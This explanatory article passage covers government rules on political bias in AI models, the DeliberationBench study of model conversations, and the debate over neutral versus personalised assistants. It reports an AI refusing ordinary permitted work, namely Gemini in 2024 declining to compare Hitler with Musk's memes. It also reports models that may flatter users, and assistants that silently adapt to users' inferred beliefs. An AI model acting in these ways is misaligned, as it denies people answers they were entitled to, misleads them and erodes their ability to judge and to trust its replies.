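In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order covers only what the government buys, so companies can still sell slanted models to the public. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

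The order could still affect ordinary customers, because developers would rather maintain one model than two. Hall complained that the order didn't explain how to define or measure bias. Three months after the agencies' deadline, the Post still found a leftward lean in most of the models. The Post's tests don't show whether the versions sold to agencies comply, since a developer can give a government version its own instructions. If the pressure eventually works, the leading models will probably become more alike, which would help customers who want balance but not those who want an AI with firm convictions.

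China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that threatens the state. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. Under a 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in November 2025, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of permitted ones.

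Chinese customers may therefore have many suppliers but almost no choice of outlook on their own country's politics. The rules don't apply to services that only people abroad can use, and foreigners who download open weights can retrain them, as Perplexity did. The rules barely cover American disputes. DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly as left-leaning as GPT-5.5 in the Post's test, probably more because of its training text than because of the Communist Party's influence.

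### Whether a close fit is good for the customer

An AI that shares its user's outlook may flatter her, since customers often reward agreement. It may also isolate her. If it is reliable on everything she can check, such as recipes, computer code and train times, she may come to trust it on questions she can't check and let it summarise the news for her. Groups with strong convictions would then have a reason to keep members on the group's own AI and to warn them that other AIs will manipulate them. Over time, the groups might lose the ability to argue with one another.

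*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some evidence on how well models fit their users' outlooks. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models, most of them about policy proposals and the rest about travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions moved in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens study balanced material and debate in small groups. The six models had much the same influence, though users rated conversations with some models higher than others.

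But the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, whereas the deliberative polls had done so by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. The spread of opinions grew slightly, though not significantly more than among the people who talked about travel. Nobody had designed these models to fit a particular outlook, and each person had only one conversation of about ten minutes, so the study can't show how years with a like-minded assistant would affect people's opinions.

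Supporters of neutral models think most customers should get both sides. Hall's respondents preferred unslanted answers, and a single neutral product is easier for outsiders to inspect than millions of personal ones. But neutrality can go wrong, as it did in 2024 when Gemini declined to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Musk's memes. Hall therefore wants models to present competing values even-handedly but to state facts plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. People will still disagree about which questions are about values and which the evidence settles, and Schaul reports that many scholars think a middle position is itself a political position that favours the stronger side.

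The case for pluralism starts from the fact that somebody has to choose an AI's defaults. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) object in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that a few developers and a small number of paid raters have chosen them for hundreds of millions of people. When asked what a wedding looks like, one early model gave priority to Western and American customs. That default doesn't help a Hindu family plan a wedding, and an AI could start from their customs without flattering anyone. Kirk and colleagues favour personal adaptation within limits that protect users and society, but they leave open who should set those limits.

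They also distinguish choosing an existing model from having one adapted to the customer. An adapted model can fit better, but one that infers a person's views from her conversations may adapt without her noticing. Someone who picks an openly Catholic assistant knows what she has chosen and can consult another when she wants a different opinion. She can't do that if her assistant has inferred that she is Catholic and adjusted its answers without telling her.
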